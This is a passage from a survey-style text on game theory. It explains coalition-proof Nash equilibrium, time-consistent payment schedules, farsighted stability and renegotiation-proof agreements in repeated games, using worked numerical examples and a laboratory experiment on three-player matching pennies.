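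Viewed from the start of the two-stage project, the first player to join would receive 4 and the second 8. The average is the Shapley share of 6, but whoever gets the first offer would rather wait. Lim proves that at least one player has a reason to wait in every convex game, unless each player adds the same amount regardless of who has already joined. So convexity, which puts the Shapley division in the core, also makes this way of paying it unattractive.

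The remedy is again to move payments without changing the totals. If the second player to join keeps 6 of the 8 and passes 2 to the first, both end with 6, so neither gains by waiting. Lim shows that suitable payments exist for any division of the grand coalition's total, as long as players can be asked to make payments as well as receive them.

Restricting the payments can bring back the threat from coalitions. Suppose that players 1 and 2 can earn 1 together and player 3 adds nothing. Lim considers a rule under which those already in split equally whatever part of the added value the newcomer does not receive. The plan that comes closest to paying newcomers what they add, among those that follow this rule and give nobody a reason to wait, gives player 3 a total of 1/12. That leaves 11/12 for players 1 and 2, who could earn 1 without player 3.

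The players in Lim's model have already committed to joining eventually, so they can delay but cannot withdraw or renegotiate. The result therefore shows a risk in recruiting members one by one. It does not undermine Petrosyan's schedules, which pay partners who have all joined.

### Who makes the payments

Petrosyan's schedule specifies what each partner should receive, but the partners still have to make the payments. Suppose each player in the two-stage project first receives half of each stage's income. Player 1 must then give player 2 the 2 that arrives at stage one, and player 2 must give back 2 at stage two. But once the stage-two income has arrived, player 2 has no further reason to pay.

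Petrosyan proves that a time-consistent schedule can be supported by a Nash equilibrium, or in continuous time by something arbitrarily close to one. The proof uses a modified game in which the scheduled payments replace the players' incomes along the cooperative trajectory. This assumes that the payments will arrive. If one player leaves the agreed path, the others notice after a short interval and keep that player's payoff as low as they can for the rest of the game. The deviator's remaining share under the agreement was worth at least that much, and the interval is too short for a large gain.

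This rules out profitable deviations by one player at a time, but the threat need not be credible. It also depends on the interval being short. When a stage lasts a year, a partner can stay in the project, break its rules and collect a year's profit before anyone reacts. Parilina and Zaccour therefore warn that these schedules generally do not protect an agreement against individual cheating.

One proposal is to save some of the early income and pay it out late. In one example, two players play a prisoner's dilemma four times, with a discount factor of 0.9. Mutual cooperation pays 10 each, mutual defection pays 4 each, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 15. Because the players know which round is the last, both would ordinarily defect throughout. Under one scheme, players who keep cooperating receive 10, 10, 5.5 and 15. A cooperator then gets as much in the last round as a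 defector would, and the extra 5 comes from the 4.5 that each player gave up in round three, with interest. A player who defects in round three gets 15 and then 4, worth 18.6 at that point, while continuing to cooperate is worth 5.5 + 0.9 × 15 = 19.

The total is the same as if each player had received 10 every round. But the players need enough rounds to save. With only two rounds, the scheme needs a discount factor of at least about 0.83. If cooperation yields 12 and mutual defection 11, no such scheme exists for fewer than five rounds, however patient the players are.

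Partners may also worry that someone will end cooperation irrationally. A schedule is proof against irrational behaviour if a player who cooperates until the breakdown and then acts alone does at least as well as by acting alone from the start. The two-stage schedule meets this condition. If cooperation ends after stage one, player 1 has received 0 and can earn 5, while player 2 has received 4 and can earn 1. Each gets 5 in total, compared with 4 from never joining. Zenkevich and Kozlovskaya designed a time-consistent Shapley division with this property for a pollution game.

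Parilina and Zaccour's savings scheme still needs somebody to hold the fund and refuse to pay a defector. It also assumes that the players stop cooperating for good after any breach. That threat has the same weakness as grim trigger, because both players would gain by starting afresh after an early breach.

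## 1987 onward: coalition-proof Nash equilibrium

In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) proposed a new test for agreements among players who can discuss strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. Such an agreement must be self-enforcing. A group that plans to break it has no one to enforce its own plan either, so a joint deviation counts against the agreement only if that deviation is also self-enforcing.

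### How the definition works

The definition builds up from small coalitions to large ones. If the players outside a coalition keep to the agreed plan, its members face a smaller game among themselves.

In a one-player game, a plan is coalition-proof if it gives the player the highest possible payoff. For larger games, the definition builds on the one for games with fewer players. A plan is *self-enforcing* if, for every coalition smaller than the full group, the members' part of the plan is coalition-proof in the game they play when everyone else's part is fixed. A plan is *coalition-proof* if it is self-enforcing and no other self-enforcing plan is better for every player.

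With two players, the only coalitions that leave somebody out are single players, so a self-enforcing plan is a Nash equilibrium. The coalition-proof plans are the Nash equilibria for which no other Nash equilibrium is better for both players. Every finite two-player game has at least one coalition-proof plan, for instance the Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which has no strong equilibrium, mutual defection is coalition-proof because it is the only Nash equilibrium.

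With three players, a plan is self-enforcing if it is a Nash equilibrium and no two players can both do better by moving to another Nash equilibrium of the two-player game they face when the third player's strategy is fixed.

Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, prove that a plan is coalition-proof exactly when no coalition, including the grand coalition, has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members. Any deviation by a single player counts as self-enforcing. A deviation by a larger coalition counts only if no smaller group within it could profit from a further self-enforcing deviation.

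A coalition-proof plan can still fail if the players doubt each other. *Coalition-proof Nash equilibria and weakly dominated strategies in aggregative games with strategic substitutes* gives an example that we can describe as a choice between trusting and playing safe. If both players trust, each gets 3. If both play safe, each gets 2. If only one trusts, that player gets 1 and the other gets 3. Mutual trust is coalition-proof because neither player gains by switching alone and both prefer it to mutual safety. But playing safe never gives a player less than trusting, and it gives more if the other player also plays safe, so a player with any doubt that the other will trust would play safe.

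### Talk among competing firms

Bernheim and Whinston (1987) applied the concept to several economic problems in a companion paper, *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria II*. One was the behaviour of Cournot oligopolists, competing firms that each choose how much to produce, with the price falling as total output rises.

The three-firm industry from the first section illustrates the test. Its profits fit a market where production is free and the price is 12 minus total output. If the firms compete, each produces 3, the price is 3 and each earns 9. Suppose two of them secretly agree to produce 2.25 each. If the third still produces 3, the price rises to 4.5 and the two earn about 10.1 each, so competition is not a strong equilibrium. But once one partner has cut its output to 2.25, the other does best by producing about 3.4, which earns it 11.4. The only pact both partners would keep is to produce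 3 each. A cartel of all three has the same problem. If each produces 2, each earns 12, but a firm that raises its output to 4 earns 16.

The same reasoning applies to Cournot competition in general. Suppose some firms switch to a self-enforcing plan that benefits them all. Each of them chooses its best output both before and after the switch, so it can gain only if its rivals produce less in total. But a firm whose rivals produce less wants to produce at least as much as before. None of the deviating firms then cuts its output, and the other firms do not change theirs, so no firm's rivals can be producing less. Such a plan therefore cannot exist. Shinohara (2009), in *Coalition-proof Nash Equilibrium of Aggregative Games*, establishes the result for a wider class of games, in which each player cares about the sum of the others' choices and wants to do less when that sum rises. Private contributions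 to a public good are another example. Yi (1999), in *On the coalition-proofness of the Pareto frontier of the set of Nash equilibria*, had already shown that in such games the Nash equilibria that no other Nash equilibrium improves on are coalition-proof.

Firms that meet only once and cannot sign contracts therefore gain nothing from talking, on this theory.

### Three-player matching pennies

Some games have no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. Moreno and Wooders analyse one in which three players each choose heads or tails at the same time.

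| | Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|
| All three coins match | 1 each | −2 |
| Any other result | −1 each | 2 |

To find the Nash equilibria, let p, q and r be the probabilities that players 1, 2 and 3 choose heads. If player 1 chooses heads, all three coins match with probability qr. If player 1 chooses tails, they match with probability (1 − q)(1 − r). Player 1 is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which means q + r = 1. The same reasoning gives p + r = 1 for player 2 and p + q = 1 for player 3, so all three probabilities must be 1/2. There are also two equilibria without randomising, in which players 1 and 2 choose the same face and player 3 chooses the other. Neither player 1 nor player 2 can then produce a match by switching alone.

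Players 1 and 2 can upset each of these equilibria together.

| Nash equilibrium | Payoff to 1 and 2 | Their joint deviation | New payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 choose heads, 3 chooses tails | −1 each | Both choose tails | 1 each |
| 1 and 2 choose tails, 3 chooses heads | −1 each | Both choose heads | 1 each |
| Each randomises equally | −1/2 each | Both choose heads | 0 each |

The deviation from the last equilibrium raises the probability that all three coins match from a quarter to a half. All three deviations are self-enforcing. The first two give players 1 and 2 their highest possible payoff. After the third, a player who switches to tails alone can never match the partner and gets −1 for certain. A coalition-proof Nash equilibrium must be a Nash equilibrium, and these deviations rule out all three of the game's Nash equilibria, so the game has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium.

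Yet players 1 and 2 have an obvious way to play. They can toss one coin in private and both choose the face it shows, while player 3 tosses another. Each of the four possible outcomes then has probability 1/4, and everyone averages 0. If player 1 or 2 deviates alone, the pair no longer matches and both lose. Player 3 does equally well with heads and tails. Because player 3 is equally likely to choose either face, players 1 and 2 cannot average more than 0 by deviating together. Neither can ally with player 3, who loses whenever they win.

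This plan is not a Nash equilibrium, because Nash equilibrium requires players to randomise independently. Moreno and Wooders therefore apply the coalition-proof test to *correlated* strategies, which assign probabilities to combinations of choices. They imagine a device that selects a combination and mails each player a sealed envelope containing a recommended choice. A coalition deviates by handing its unopened envelopes to a second device, which may replace the recommendations. A correlated strategy that passes the test is called a coalition-proof correlated equilibrium.

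Moreno and Wooders prove that three-player matching pennies has exactly one coalition-proof equilibrium when players can correlate their choices. Players 1 and 2 can always secure an average of 0 by both following the same coin toss, and player 3 can do so by tossing a coin alone. Since the payoffs sum to zero, everyone must average exactly 0. Player 3 must also choose heads half the time, because otherwise the other two would both choose player 3's more likely face. If, in addition, no single player wants to disobey, the only possible agreement is for players 1 and 2 to choose the same face, with the four combinations of their face and player 3's equally likely.

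Allowing correlation can also remove solutions. Suppose two firms consider entering a market that can support only one. If both enter, each loses 2. If one enters, it earns 1 and the other loses 1. If neither enters, both get 0. When each enters with probability 1/2, each loses 1/2 on average. This is a coalition-proof Nash equilibrium because one firm is worse off in each of the other two Nash equilibria. But if the firms can talk, they can toss a coin to decide which of them enters. Both then average 0, and neither gains by ignoring the coin.

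### The 1998 experiment

Moreno and Wooders (1998), in *An Experimental Study of Communication and Coordination in Noncooperative Games*, tested a three-player version of matching pennies in a laboratory. The players, called Blue, Red and White, each chose a circle or a square. If all three choices matched, Blue and Red earned $7.50 each and White earned nothing. Otherwise White earned $15 and the others earned nothing. Before choosing, the players had 15 minutes to exchange typed messages, either with the whole group or privately with one other player. They played once and stayed anonymous, so they could not credibly promise side payments or punish a broken promise later.

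In 69 plays, Blue and Red chose the same figure 59 times and won 31 times (45%). The correlated solution predicts that they win 50% of the time, the mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium 25%, and the other two Nash equilibria 0%. Blue's and Red's choices were strongly correlated with each other, but not measurably with White's.

In the remaining 10 plays, Blue and Red mismatched, which the theory predicts should never happen. According to the chat logs, most of these were mistakes. In four, one of the pair suggested a last-minute change and left the other unsure what to do. In three, a player chose a different figure from the one agreed. Only one pair seems to have missed the point of coordinating. In the transcript that Moreno and Wooders reproduce, Blue and Red spend much of the session discussing whether telling White the truth would work as a double bluff. They finally settle on the circle,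 at Red's suggestion, but Red then chooses the square while Blue chooses the circle.

Moreno and Wooders therefore added a chance that a player picks a figure at random instead of the intended one. They estimated this chance at 16%. With such errors allowed, the correlated solution fitted the data well. The test statistic, which is larger when the fit is worse, was 4.4, below the 12.6 needed to reject the solution. Even a mixture of all three Nash equilibria with errors was rejected, at 34.6 against a cut-off of 9.5. In further sessions, 60 people played three times, with new partners each time. The estimated error rate fell from 14.5% in first plays to 2.5% in later ones, where Blue and Red mismatched only once in 40 plays.

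This is good evidence that people who can talk will coordinate in pairs, and that theories limited to independent choices can fail to predict this. It is weaker evidence for coalition-proofness in particular, because the correlated solution in this game withstands *every* joint deviation, including those that would not last. The experiment therefore could not show whether people disregard deviations that would not last, which is what separates coalition-proofness from the stronger test.

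### When players talk, and to whom

The result of the correlated test depends on when players can plan a deviation. Ezra Einy and Bezalel Peleg (1992), in *Coalition-Proof Communication Equilibria*, let coalitions form after each player has learned their recommended choice. Moreno and Wooders let coalitions form before players learn their recommendations, and use the game of Chicken to compare the two versions.

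| | Other yields | Other holds firm |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Hold firm** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose a plan selects mutual yielding and each of the two one-sided outcomes with probability 1/3. Both players average 5, and neither gains by disobeying. Another plan that both would obey selects mutual yielding half the time and each one-sided outcome a quarter of the time, for an average of 5.25. If the players talk before they read their recommendations, both prefer the second plan, so the first is not coalition-proof. But a player who has already read "hold firm" expects 7, the highest payoff in the game, and will refuse any change. The first plan therefore passes Einy and Peleg's test. Moreno and Wooders argue that players who can talk early will make such improvements before the recommendations arrive.

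Both versions let any group communicate. Milgrom and Roberts (1996), in *Coalition-Proofness and Correlation with Arbitrary Communication Possibilities*, extended the correlated test to cases where some coalitions cannot form, perhaps because their members cannot talk. In matching pennies, if players 1 and 2 could not plan together, all three Nash equilibria would pass the test, because no coalition that includes player 3 can make all its members better off. Predicting which agreements will last therefore requires knowing who can talk privately to whom.

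### Recruiting outsiders

Once a coalition has deviated, the definition allows further deviations only by groups inside it, a restriction critics call nestedness. Xue (1999), in *Negotiation-Proof Nash Equilibrium*, gives a three-player game in which this restriction determines the outcome. These are the payoffs at the agreement and after two successive changes.

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
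|---|---|---|---|
| Original agreement | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 deviate | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 3 responds | 1 | 4 | 1 |

The original agreement is a Nash equilibrium but is not coalition-proof, because players 1 and 2 can jointly deviate to raise their payoffs to 3, and neither would then want to depart from the new plan. The definition does not account for player 3, who was not part of the deviation but can gain by responding to it. That response leaves player 1 worse off than under the original agreement, so Xue argues that player 1 would never join the deviation.

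Whether this is convincing depends on what player 3 knows. In a one-shot game everyone chooses at the same time, so player 3 can respond to the deal only by learning of it or guessing it beforehand. If the other two make the deal secretly and player 3 suspects nothing, they get 3 each. If player 3 works out from the payoffs that they will deviate, player 3 will choose the response from the start, which leads to the last row of the table, the game's only coalition-proof equilibrium. Nestedness is therefore easier to defend when groups make deals privately than when everyone negotiates openly.

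Even players who plot in private might approach outsiders. Xue describes a proposal by Bhaskar Chakravorti and Charles Kahn that allows some members of a deviating coalition to do this. The outsiders don't know about the earlier deal, so they join only if any move that would hurt them would also hurt one of the members who recruited them.

The restriction also has a technical purpose. Each further deviation involves fewer players, so the chain must end with a single player, and the definition can build up from that case. If anyone may respond to anyone, objections can cycle. In 1989 Joseph Greenberg restated coalition-proofness using von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea of a stable set, which can handle such cycles. Plans in a stable set do not defeat one another, and each plan outside the set is defeated by at least one plan in it. Greenberg's restatement still allows objections only from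 inside the deviating group, but it shows where to lift that restriction, and his later model of open negotiation lifts it. However, that model can select plans that are not Nash equilibria, and such plans need an enforcer.

Xue keeps the negotiation open but requires the final agreement to be a Nash equilibrium. Any coalition can announce what it will do if the others keep to their plans, and any other coalition can respond. Players judge each step by where it will eventually lead. In the example above, both the original agreement and the one in the last row survive.

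Farsightedness also answers an objection by Michael Chwe. In Chwe's example, three players get 2 each, and two of them could move to 3 each. Coalition-proofness rules out this move because one of the two would then deviate again. But that second deviation would raise both their payoffs to 4, so it should not deter them. The risk is that the other partner could then take 5 and leave the first with 0. Xue's farsighted players stay at 2 each because they cannot expect the move to benefit them in the end.

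This approach does not settle where two people will meet when they want to meet but prefer different places. Xue's first definition has two solutions, each of which arbitrarily favours one person. A weaker version always gives a single set of equilibria in finite games, but here that set includes both meeting places.

Chander (2015), in *An Infinitely Farsighted Stable Set*, considers deviators who merge with outsiders. In Chander's example, smoke from two factories lowers a laundry's profits. Members of a coalition can share the coalition's profits, which are as follows.

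| Coalition | Total profit ($) |
|---|---|
| Factory 1 | 3,000 |
| Factory 2 | 8,000 |
| Laundry | 24,000 |
| Both factories | 15,000 |
| Factory 1 and laundry | 31,000 |
| Factory 2 and laundry | 36,000 |
| All three | 40,000 |

Suppose factory 1, factory 2 and the laundry have agreed to take $5,250, $9,750 and $25,000 respectively. Factory 2 and the laundry can leave together and take $10,000 and $26,000. But factory 2 can then leave the laundry, join factory 1 and take $11,000 of their joint $15,000. The laundry ends up alone with $24,000, less than under the original agreement, so it should have been wary of leaving. A definition that considers further deviations only by smaller groups within the departing group would not account for this danger.

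Chander calls a deviation credible if no credible deviation defeats it. This definition is circular, so the credible deviations have to be found as a stable set, and such a set may not exist. Chander proves that suitable sets exist in three-player games of this kind, where merging never lowers total profits, and in convex games with any number of players. Because the profit table assumes that members of a coalition can commit to their joint plan, the result does not directly repair coalition-proofness in games where players cannot commit.

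### When nothing passes

Matching pennies has a solution when players can correlate their play, but some other games have none even then. Moreno and Wooders take an example from Einy and Peleg in which any two of the three players can secure a total of 5 and leave the third with 0, and the way the 5 is divided depends on which two players form the pair.

| Pair | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
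| 1 and 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The payoffs never total more than 5, so in any plan somebody averages at most 5/3. Suppose it is player 1. Player 1 can offer to join player 3, for payoffs of 2 and 3. Player 3 accepts, because in any correlated equilibrium where player 1 is the worst off, player 3 averages at most 2.6. Neither gains by leaving the new pair, since player 3 is getting the maximum and player 1 could expect at most 5/3 from switching back. By symmetry, whoever is worst off can upset the plan in this way.

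Some games are guaranteed to have a coalition-proof equilibrium. A strategy is strictly dominated if the player has another that does better whatever the other players do. Players' strictly dominated strategies are deleted, and the process is repeated with the strategies that remain. Moreno and Wooders prove that if one of the surviving outcomes is at least as good for everyone as all the others, it is coalition-proof. A group could do better only by using a deleted strategy, and one of its members would then gain by dropping that strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the simplest case, only mutual defection survives.

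Ambrus (2006), in *Coalitional Rationalizability*, argues that because some games have no coalition-proof equilibrium, the concept is also doubtful in games that do have one. In one example, three players each have three strategies, and the only coalition-proof equilibrium has everyone playing the third. All three would be better off if everyone used only the first two, however they then played. But the smaller game with just those two strategies has no coalition-proof equilibrium. Playing the third strategies therefore qualifies as coalition-proof only because the players have no specific self-enforcing agreement to move to.

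Ambrus's remedy lets players agree on which strategies to avoid without agreeing on exactly what to play. A coalition rules out some of its members' strategies if, for any given belief about outsiders, every member expects a higher payoff under the restriction than they could get by using an excluded strategy. The players then restrict the remaining strategies in the same way until they find no further restrictions. Ambrus proves that some strategies always survive and that the order of the restrictions does not affect the result.

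For example, three players vote secretly on how to divide a dollar, and any division with at least two votes takes effect. Each player also receives $100 if all three vote for divisions that give everyone at least 25 cents. This game has no coalition-proof equilibrium, because two players can always agree to exclude the third or change the shares. Yet nobody would risk $100 for a few more cents. Ambrus's procedure rules out every vote that gives any player less than 25 cents, but it does not predict how the remaining 25 cents are divided.

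Every strong equilibrium survives this procedure, but a coalition-proof equilibrium may not. Coalition-proof equilibria in which no player randomises always survive if every game formed by removing some of the players' strategies also has a coalition-proof equilibrium. Ambrus's players each work out the restrictions alone, by reasoning from the payoffs, so the theory does not cover what would change if they could talk.

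The procedure can also leave everyone worse off. Suppose three players have an equilibrium that gives each a payoff of 3. Whatever player 3 does, players 1 and 2 do best by switching strategies together. If player 3 does not react, they get 4 each and player 3 gets 0. Player 3 therefore prepares for the switch, which leaves players 1 and 2 with 2 each and player 3 with 1. All three would prefer the original equilibrium, but players 1 and 2 cannot commit to not switching.

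## 1987 onward: coalition-proofness in games with several stages

An agreement about a game with several stages usually includes threats to be carried out in later stages. When the time comes to carry out a threat, the players may all prefer to drop it, and they cannot commit in advance to going through with it. Bernheim and colleagues therefore gave a second definition in 1987, perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium, which applies the coalition-proof test in every subgame.

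### A definition that builds up twice

The one-shot definition builds up from small coalitions to large ones. The version for several stages also builds up from short games to long ones. With one player and one stage, a plan passes if it gives the player the highest possible payoff. For any larger game, suppose the definition already covers games with fewer players or fewer stages. A plan is then *perfectly self-enforcing* if it meets two conditions:

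- For every coalition smaller than the full group, the members' part of the plan is perfectly coalition-proof in the game they face when everyone else's strategies are fixed.
- In every later subgame, what remains of the plan is perfectly coalition-proof.

A plan is *perfectly coalition-proof* if it is perfectly self-enforcing and no other perfectly self-enforcing plan is better for every player.

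Subgame perfection requires only that no single player would refuse to carry out a punishment. The second condition also requires that the players have no better plan to switch to together.

### A threat that both players would drop

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Ray (2006) gives an example in which two players play the following game in each of two stages. Each player's total payoff is the undiscounted sum of their payoffs from both stages.

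| | Other cooperates | Other competes | Other fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Compete** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **Fight** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Played once, the game has two Nash equilibria without randomising. Both players compete and get 3 each, or both fight and get 1 each.

The players can cooperate in the first stage of a subgame perfect equilibrium. They agree to compete in the second stage if both have cooperated, and to fight if either has not. A player who keeps the agreement gets 4 + 3 = 7, while one who cheats gets 5 + 1 = 6. The threat is credible in Selten's sense, because a player who refuses to fight while the other fights gets 0 instead of 1.

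Now suppose the players can talk again before the second stage. If one has cheated, both would still rather compete and get 3 each than fight and get 1 each. Competing is also an equilibrium, so each can trust the other to switch. A player who cheats can therefore expect 5 + 3 = 8, which is more than the 7 from cooperating. In the only perfectly coalition-proof outcome, the players compete twice and get 6 each.

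Xue (1996), in *Coalitional Stability in Strategic Situations*, uses an example from Bernheim and colleagues in which a second chance to talk leaves each player worse off. The players get 9 each if they can talk only at the start and 8 each if they can talk before both stages.

A threat survives if a player would object to dropping it. Suppose the equilibrium that pays 1 each were replaced by two lopsided ones, each paying 4 to a different player and 1 to the other. The players could then agree that anyone who cheats in the first stage gets the 1. The cheat would like to go back to 3 each, but the victim expects 4 and would refuse. Cheating would once again pay only 6 in total, so the players can cooperate in the first stage and get 7.

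### Keeping a rival out

Bernheim and Whinston applied the theory to entry deterrence by oligopolists and to cooperation in games with a last stage. An example shows why entry deterrence is a natural case. Two established firms earn 6 each if a rival stays out. If the rival enters, they earn 4 each if they accommodate it, 1 each if both cut prices, and 0 each if only one does. The rival gains 2 if they accommodate it and loses 1 if both cut prices.

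Once both established firms are cutting prices, neither gains by stopping alone. The price war is therefore an equilibrium between them, and subgame perfection lets them keep the entrant out by threatening it. But after entry, both would gain by calling off the war, and neither would then want to restart it. The entrant foresees this and enters. A single established firm with the same payoffs could not make the threat even under subgame perfection, because it could stop without anyone's agreement.

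### Long games with a last stage

Without renegotiation, players may still be able to cooperate when they know which stage is last, provided the one-shot game has several equilibria. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, proved that under weak conditions, subgame-perfect equilibria of a long enough finite game can come close to any average payoffs that the folk theorem allows. If the players in Ray's first example meet ten times, they can cooperate nine times and compete in the last round, for a total of 39 each. They sustain this by threatening to fight in all the remaining rounds if anyone deviates.

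If they can renegotiate, they get only 30. They will compete in the tenth round whatever happened earlier, so they have no threat to use in the ninth and compete there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

Bernheim and Ray (1989), in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*, turned this reasoning into a general definition. It starts with the one-shot equilibria and discards any that the players would all give up for another. The remaining equilibria are the only rewards and punishments available one stage earlier, so they determine which plans the players can sustain over the last two stages. The same test then removes some of those plans, and the process continues back to the first stage. With two players, this gives the same result as perfect coalition-proofness.

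According to Benoit and Krishna (1993), in *Renegotiation in Finitely Repeated Games*, the average payoffs from such plans approach one of two kinds of limit as the game gets longer. One is a single point, which may be wasteful, as in the example above, where the players average 3 each although 4 each is possible. The other is a connected part of the efficient frontier, which consists of the payoffs that no alternative improves for everyone.

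### Cooperation that breaks down periodically

Cooperation can also rise and fall on a schedule. In another of Ray's examples, a lender decides how much to lend and which of two projects the borrower must put the loan into. With illustrative numbers, the interest rate is 25%, and after interest the borrower earns 35% of the loan from project A or 10% from project B. The lender gets the same interest either way. The penalty for default is fixed at 125, so in a single stage the largest safe loan is 100, on which the borrower owes 125.

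One stage before the last, the lender can threaten to choose project B next time if the borrower defaults. On a loan of 100, that would cost the borrower 25. The borrower will now repay up to 150, so the loan can rise to 120. The threat survives renegotiation because Ray assumes that players change a plan only if all of them strictly gain, and the lender would gain nothing by dropping the threat.

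Now suppose project B can absorb at most 110. One stage earlier still, the lender would need to threaten to put the coming loan of 120 into B. But B is too small for that loan, so the lender's interest would fall from 30 to at most 27.5. After a default, both parties would prefer to use A, so the threat is not credible. Postponing the punishment to the last stage also fails, because the lender needs the last-stage threat to make the loan of 120 safe.

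The loan therefore drops back to 100. That does fit into B, so the threat works again one stage earlier. In a six-stage game, the loans are 120, 100, 120, 100, 120 and 100. This is the only renegotiation-proof outcome, even though nobody defaults and the projects never change.

The cycle depends on how an indifferent lender behaves. If the lender agreed to the borrower's request whenever doing so cost the lender nothing, the threat would never work and every loan would be 100.

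### When an equilibrium exists

Three-player matching pennies has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. The definition for games with several stages applies to every subgame, so a longer game that contains matching pennies as a subgame has no perfectly coalition-proof equilibrium, even if no player would choose to reach that subgame. Xue avoids this by using the weaker version of negotiation-proofness in each subgame, so every finite game has a renegotiation-proof equilibrium.

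Another way out would be to assume that groups do not talk, and that players use a theory to work out which equilibrium to expect. Peleg (1992), in *On Perfectly Coalition-proof Nash Equilibria*, objects that this is possible only in theory, because players in real games can almost always communicate somehow and nobody can prevent coalitions from coordinating.

A coalition-proof equilibrium always exists in finite games where players move one at a time, see all earlier moves and are never indifferent between two outcomes. Working backwards gives a single best choice at every point. A coalition planning a deviation must reason the same way. Its last member to move will make the best choice, the member before will anticipate this, and so they will all make the choices they would have made without the coalition.

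In such games, players gain nothing by talking unless they can also sign contracts. *The Subgame Perfect Core* (Chander and Wooders, 2016) gives an example with two moves. Player 1 can stop, which pays 2 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, or pass. If player 1 passes, player 2 chooses between the payoffs (4, 2) and (1, 3). Both players prefer (4, 2) to stopping, but player 2 would choose (1, 3), so player 1 stops.

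Chander and Wooders then allow the players to sign a contract on how to divide the final total, which is at most 6. Player 1 must get at least 2, the payoff from stopping, and player 2 must get at least 3, the payoff available at the second move. Any division of the 6 that gives player 2 between 3 and 4 meets both conditions. These divisions form the subgame-perfect core, which no coalition can improve on at any point in the game. Only players who still have moves to make can form a coalition, so player 1 cannot join one once player 2's turn comes.

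### Bargaining one offer at a time

Coalition-proofness can also lead to the core without a contract signed in advance. In Moldovanu's *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria and the Core in Three-Player Games* (1992), the player with the initiative proposes a coalition and a division of its earnings, or passes the initiative to another player. If all the members accept, they collect their shares, outsiders get nothing and the game ends. A player who rejects the proposal takes the initiative. The players use stationary strategies, meaning they respond to the current proposal in the same way whatever happened earlier.

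In one example, a seller has an object worth nothing to the seller, 1 to the first buyer and 2 to the second. In one subgame-perfect equilibrium, the object always sells for 0.5. The seller accepts this price because holding out would only bring the same offers again. But if the second buyer is about to get the object for 0.5, the seller and the first buyer can both gain by agreeing on 0.6. The second buyer's strategy is never to pay more than 0.5, so the seller has no reason to abandon the new deal. Coalition-proofness rules out every price below 1. At 1 or above, the first buyer cannot gain by outbidding the second, and these are also the prices in the core.

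Moldovanu proves that when players can share a coalition's earnings freely and the core is nonempty, coalition-proof bargaining leads to a division in the core, and any core division can result. If the core is empty, only a pair can reach agreement. Each player then requires a fixed amount to join, and any two players' amounts add up to what that pair can earn.

In the three-player example from the first section, any pair earns 6, so each player's price is 3. If all three together earn only 8, they cannot pay everyone 3. Two players form a pair, take 3 each and leave the third with nothing, although including the third would have produced 2 more. If the three together earn 9, they can pay everyone exactly 3, and if they earn 10, the bargaining can end anywhere in the core. Strong equilibrium makes no prediction when the total is 8, because some coalition can always object.

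The result depends on stationary strategies. Without them, something like the folk theorem holds again, and many more divisions become possible. Moldovanu leaves open whether a coalition-proof equilibrium exists when there are more than three players and the core is empty. Moldovanu also concedes that a concept that assumes coalitions can form may seem a poor tool for explaining how they form, but defends it as a useful simplification.

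### Who can talk, and when the game ends

Perfect coalition-proofness assumes that any coalition can meet before every stage. A player who is thinking of cheating can therefore count on the victim's help in cancelling the punishment. Xue considers this a very demanding assumption. Suppose the players in Ray's two-stage game get to talk again only with probability p, and otherwise carry out the agreed punishment. A cheat then expects

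5 + 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 6 + 2p.

This exceeds the 7 from cooperating only if p is above 1/2. A threat that both players would prefer to drop can therefore sustain cooperation if they are unlikely to have the chance to drop it.

The outcome also depends on whose consent a change requires. In the entry example, suppose a large customer is a party to the agreement and benefits from price wars. If everyone must consent, the customer can stop the firms from calling off a price war, so the entrant stays out. Under perfect coalition-proofness, the two firms can call it off without the customer. Ray restricts the analysis of renegotiation to two players partly because, with more players, smaller coalitions would also matter.

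The definition works backwards from the last stage, so it cannot be applied directly to a game without one. Bargaining in Moldovanu's model can in principle go on forever, but stationary strategies allow the one-shot definition to be used alongside subgame perfection. Moldovanu writes that it is "not at all clear" how to extend the perfect version to games with infinitely many nested subgames. Vartiainen (2011) describes a similar difficulty in theories of coalition formation, where there may be no final step that settles the payoffs. For infinitely repeated games, Bernheim and Ray, and Farrell and Maskin in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (1989), replaced the backward recursion with a comparison among the continuations of a single equilibrium.

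## 1989 onward: repeated agreements whose punishments can be renegotiated

Grim trigger deters cheating only if the players expect the punishment to go ahead. After a breach both would rather start afresh, so the victim might propose to overlook it "just this once", as Farrell and Maskin (1989) put it in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium*. With a discount factor of 1/2, a player who expects forgiveness does better by cheating, because taking 3 now and returning to cooperation in the next round is worth 3 + 4/2 = 5, while keeping the agreement is worth 4.

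A subgame-perfect equilibrium is weakly renegotiation-proof if none of its continuations is better for both players than another. Grim trigger fails because its continuations include both endless cooperation and endless defection, and players who think they can cooperate have no reason to settle for defection. Bernheim and Ray independently arrived at the same condition and called it internal consistency.

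As in games with a last stage, a threat can survive if at least one player would object to dropping it.

### Penance

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma survives this test if the punishment benefits the victim. Suppose that after a breach, the cheat must cooperate for one round while the victim defects, which gives the cheat −1 and the victim 3. Both then go back to cooperating. If the cheat refuses to accept the punishment, it is due again in the next round. With a discount factor of 1/2, these are the possible payoffs from the round after the breach onward.

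| What follows the breach | Cheat | Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Both defect forever | 0 | 0 |
| One round of penance, then cooperation | 1 | 5 |
| Immediate forgiveness | 4 | 4 |

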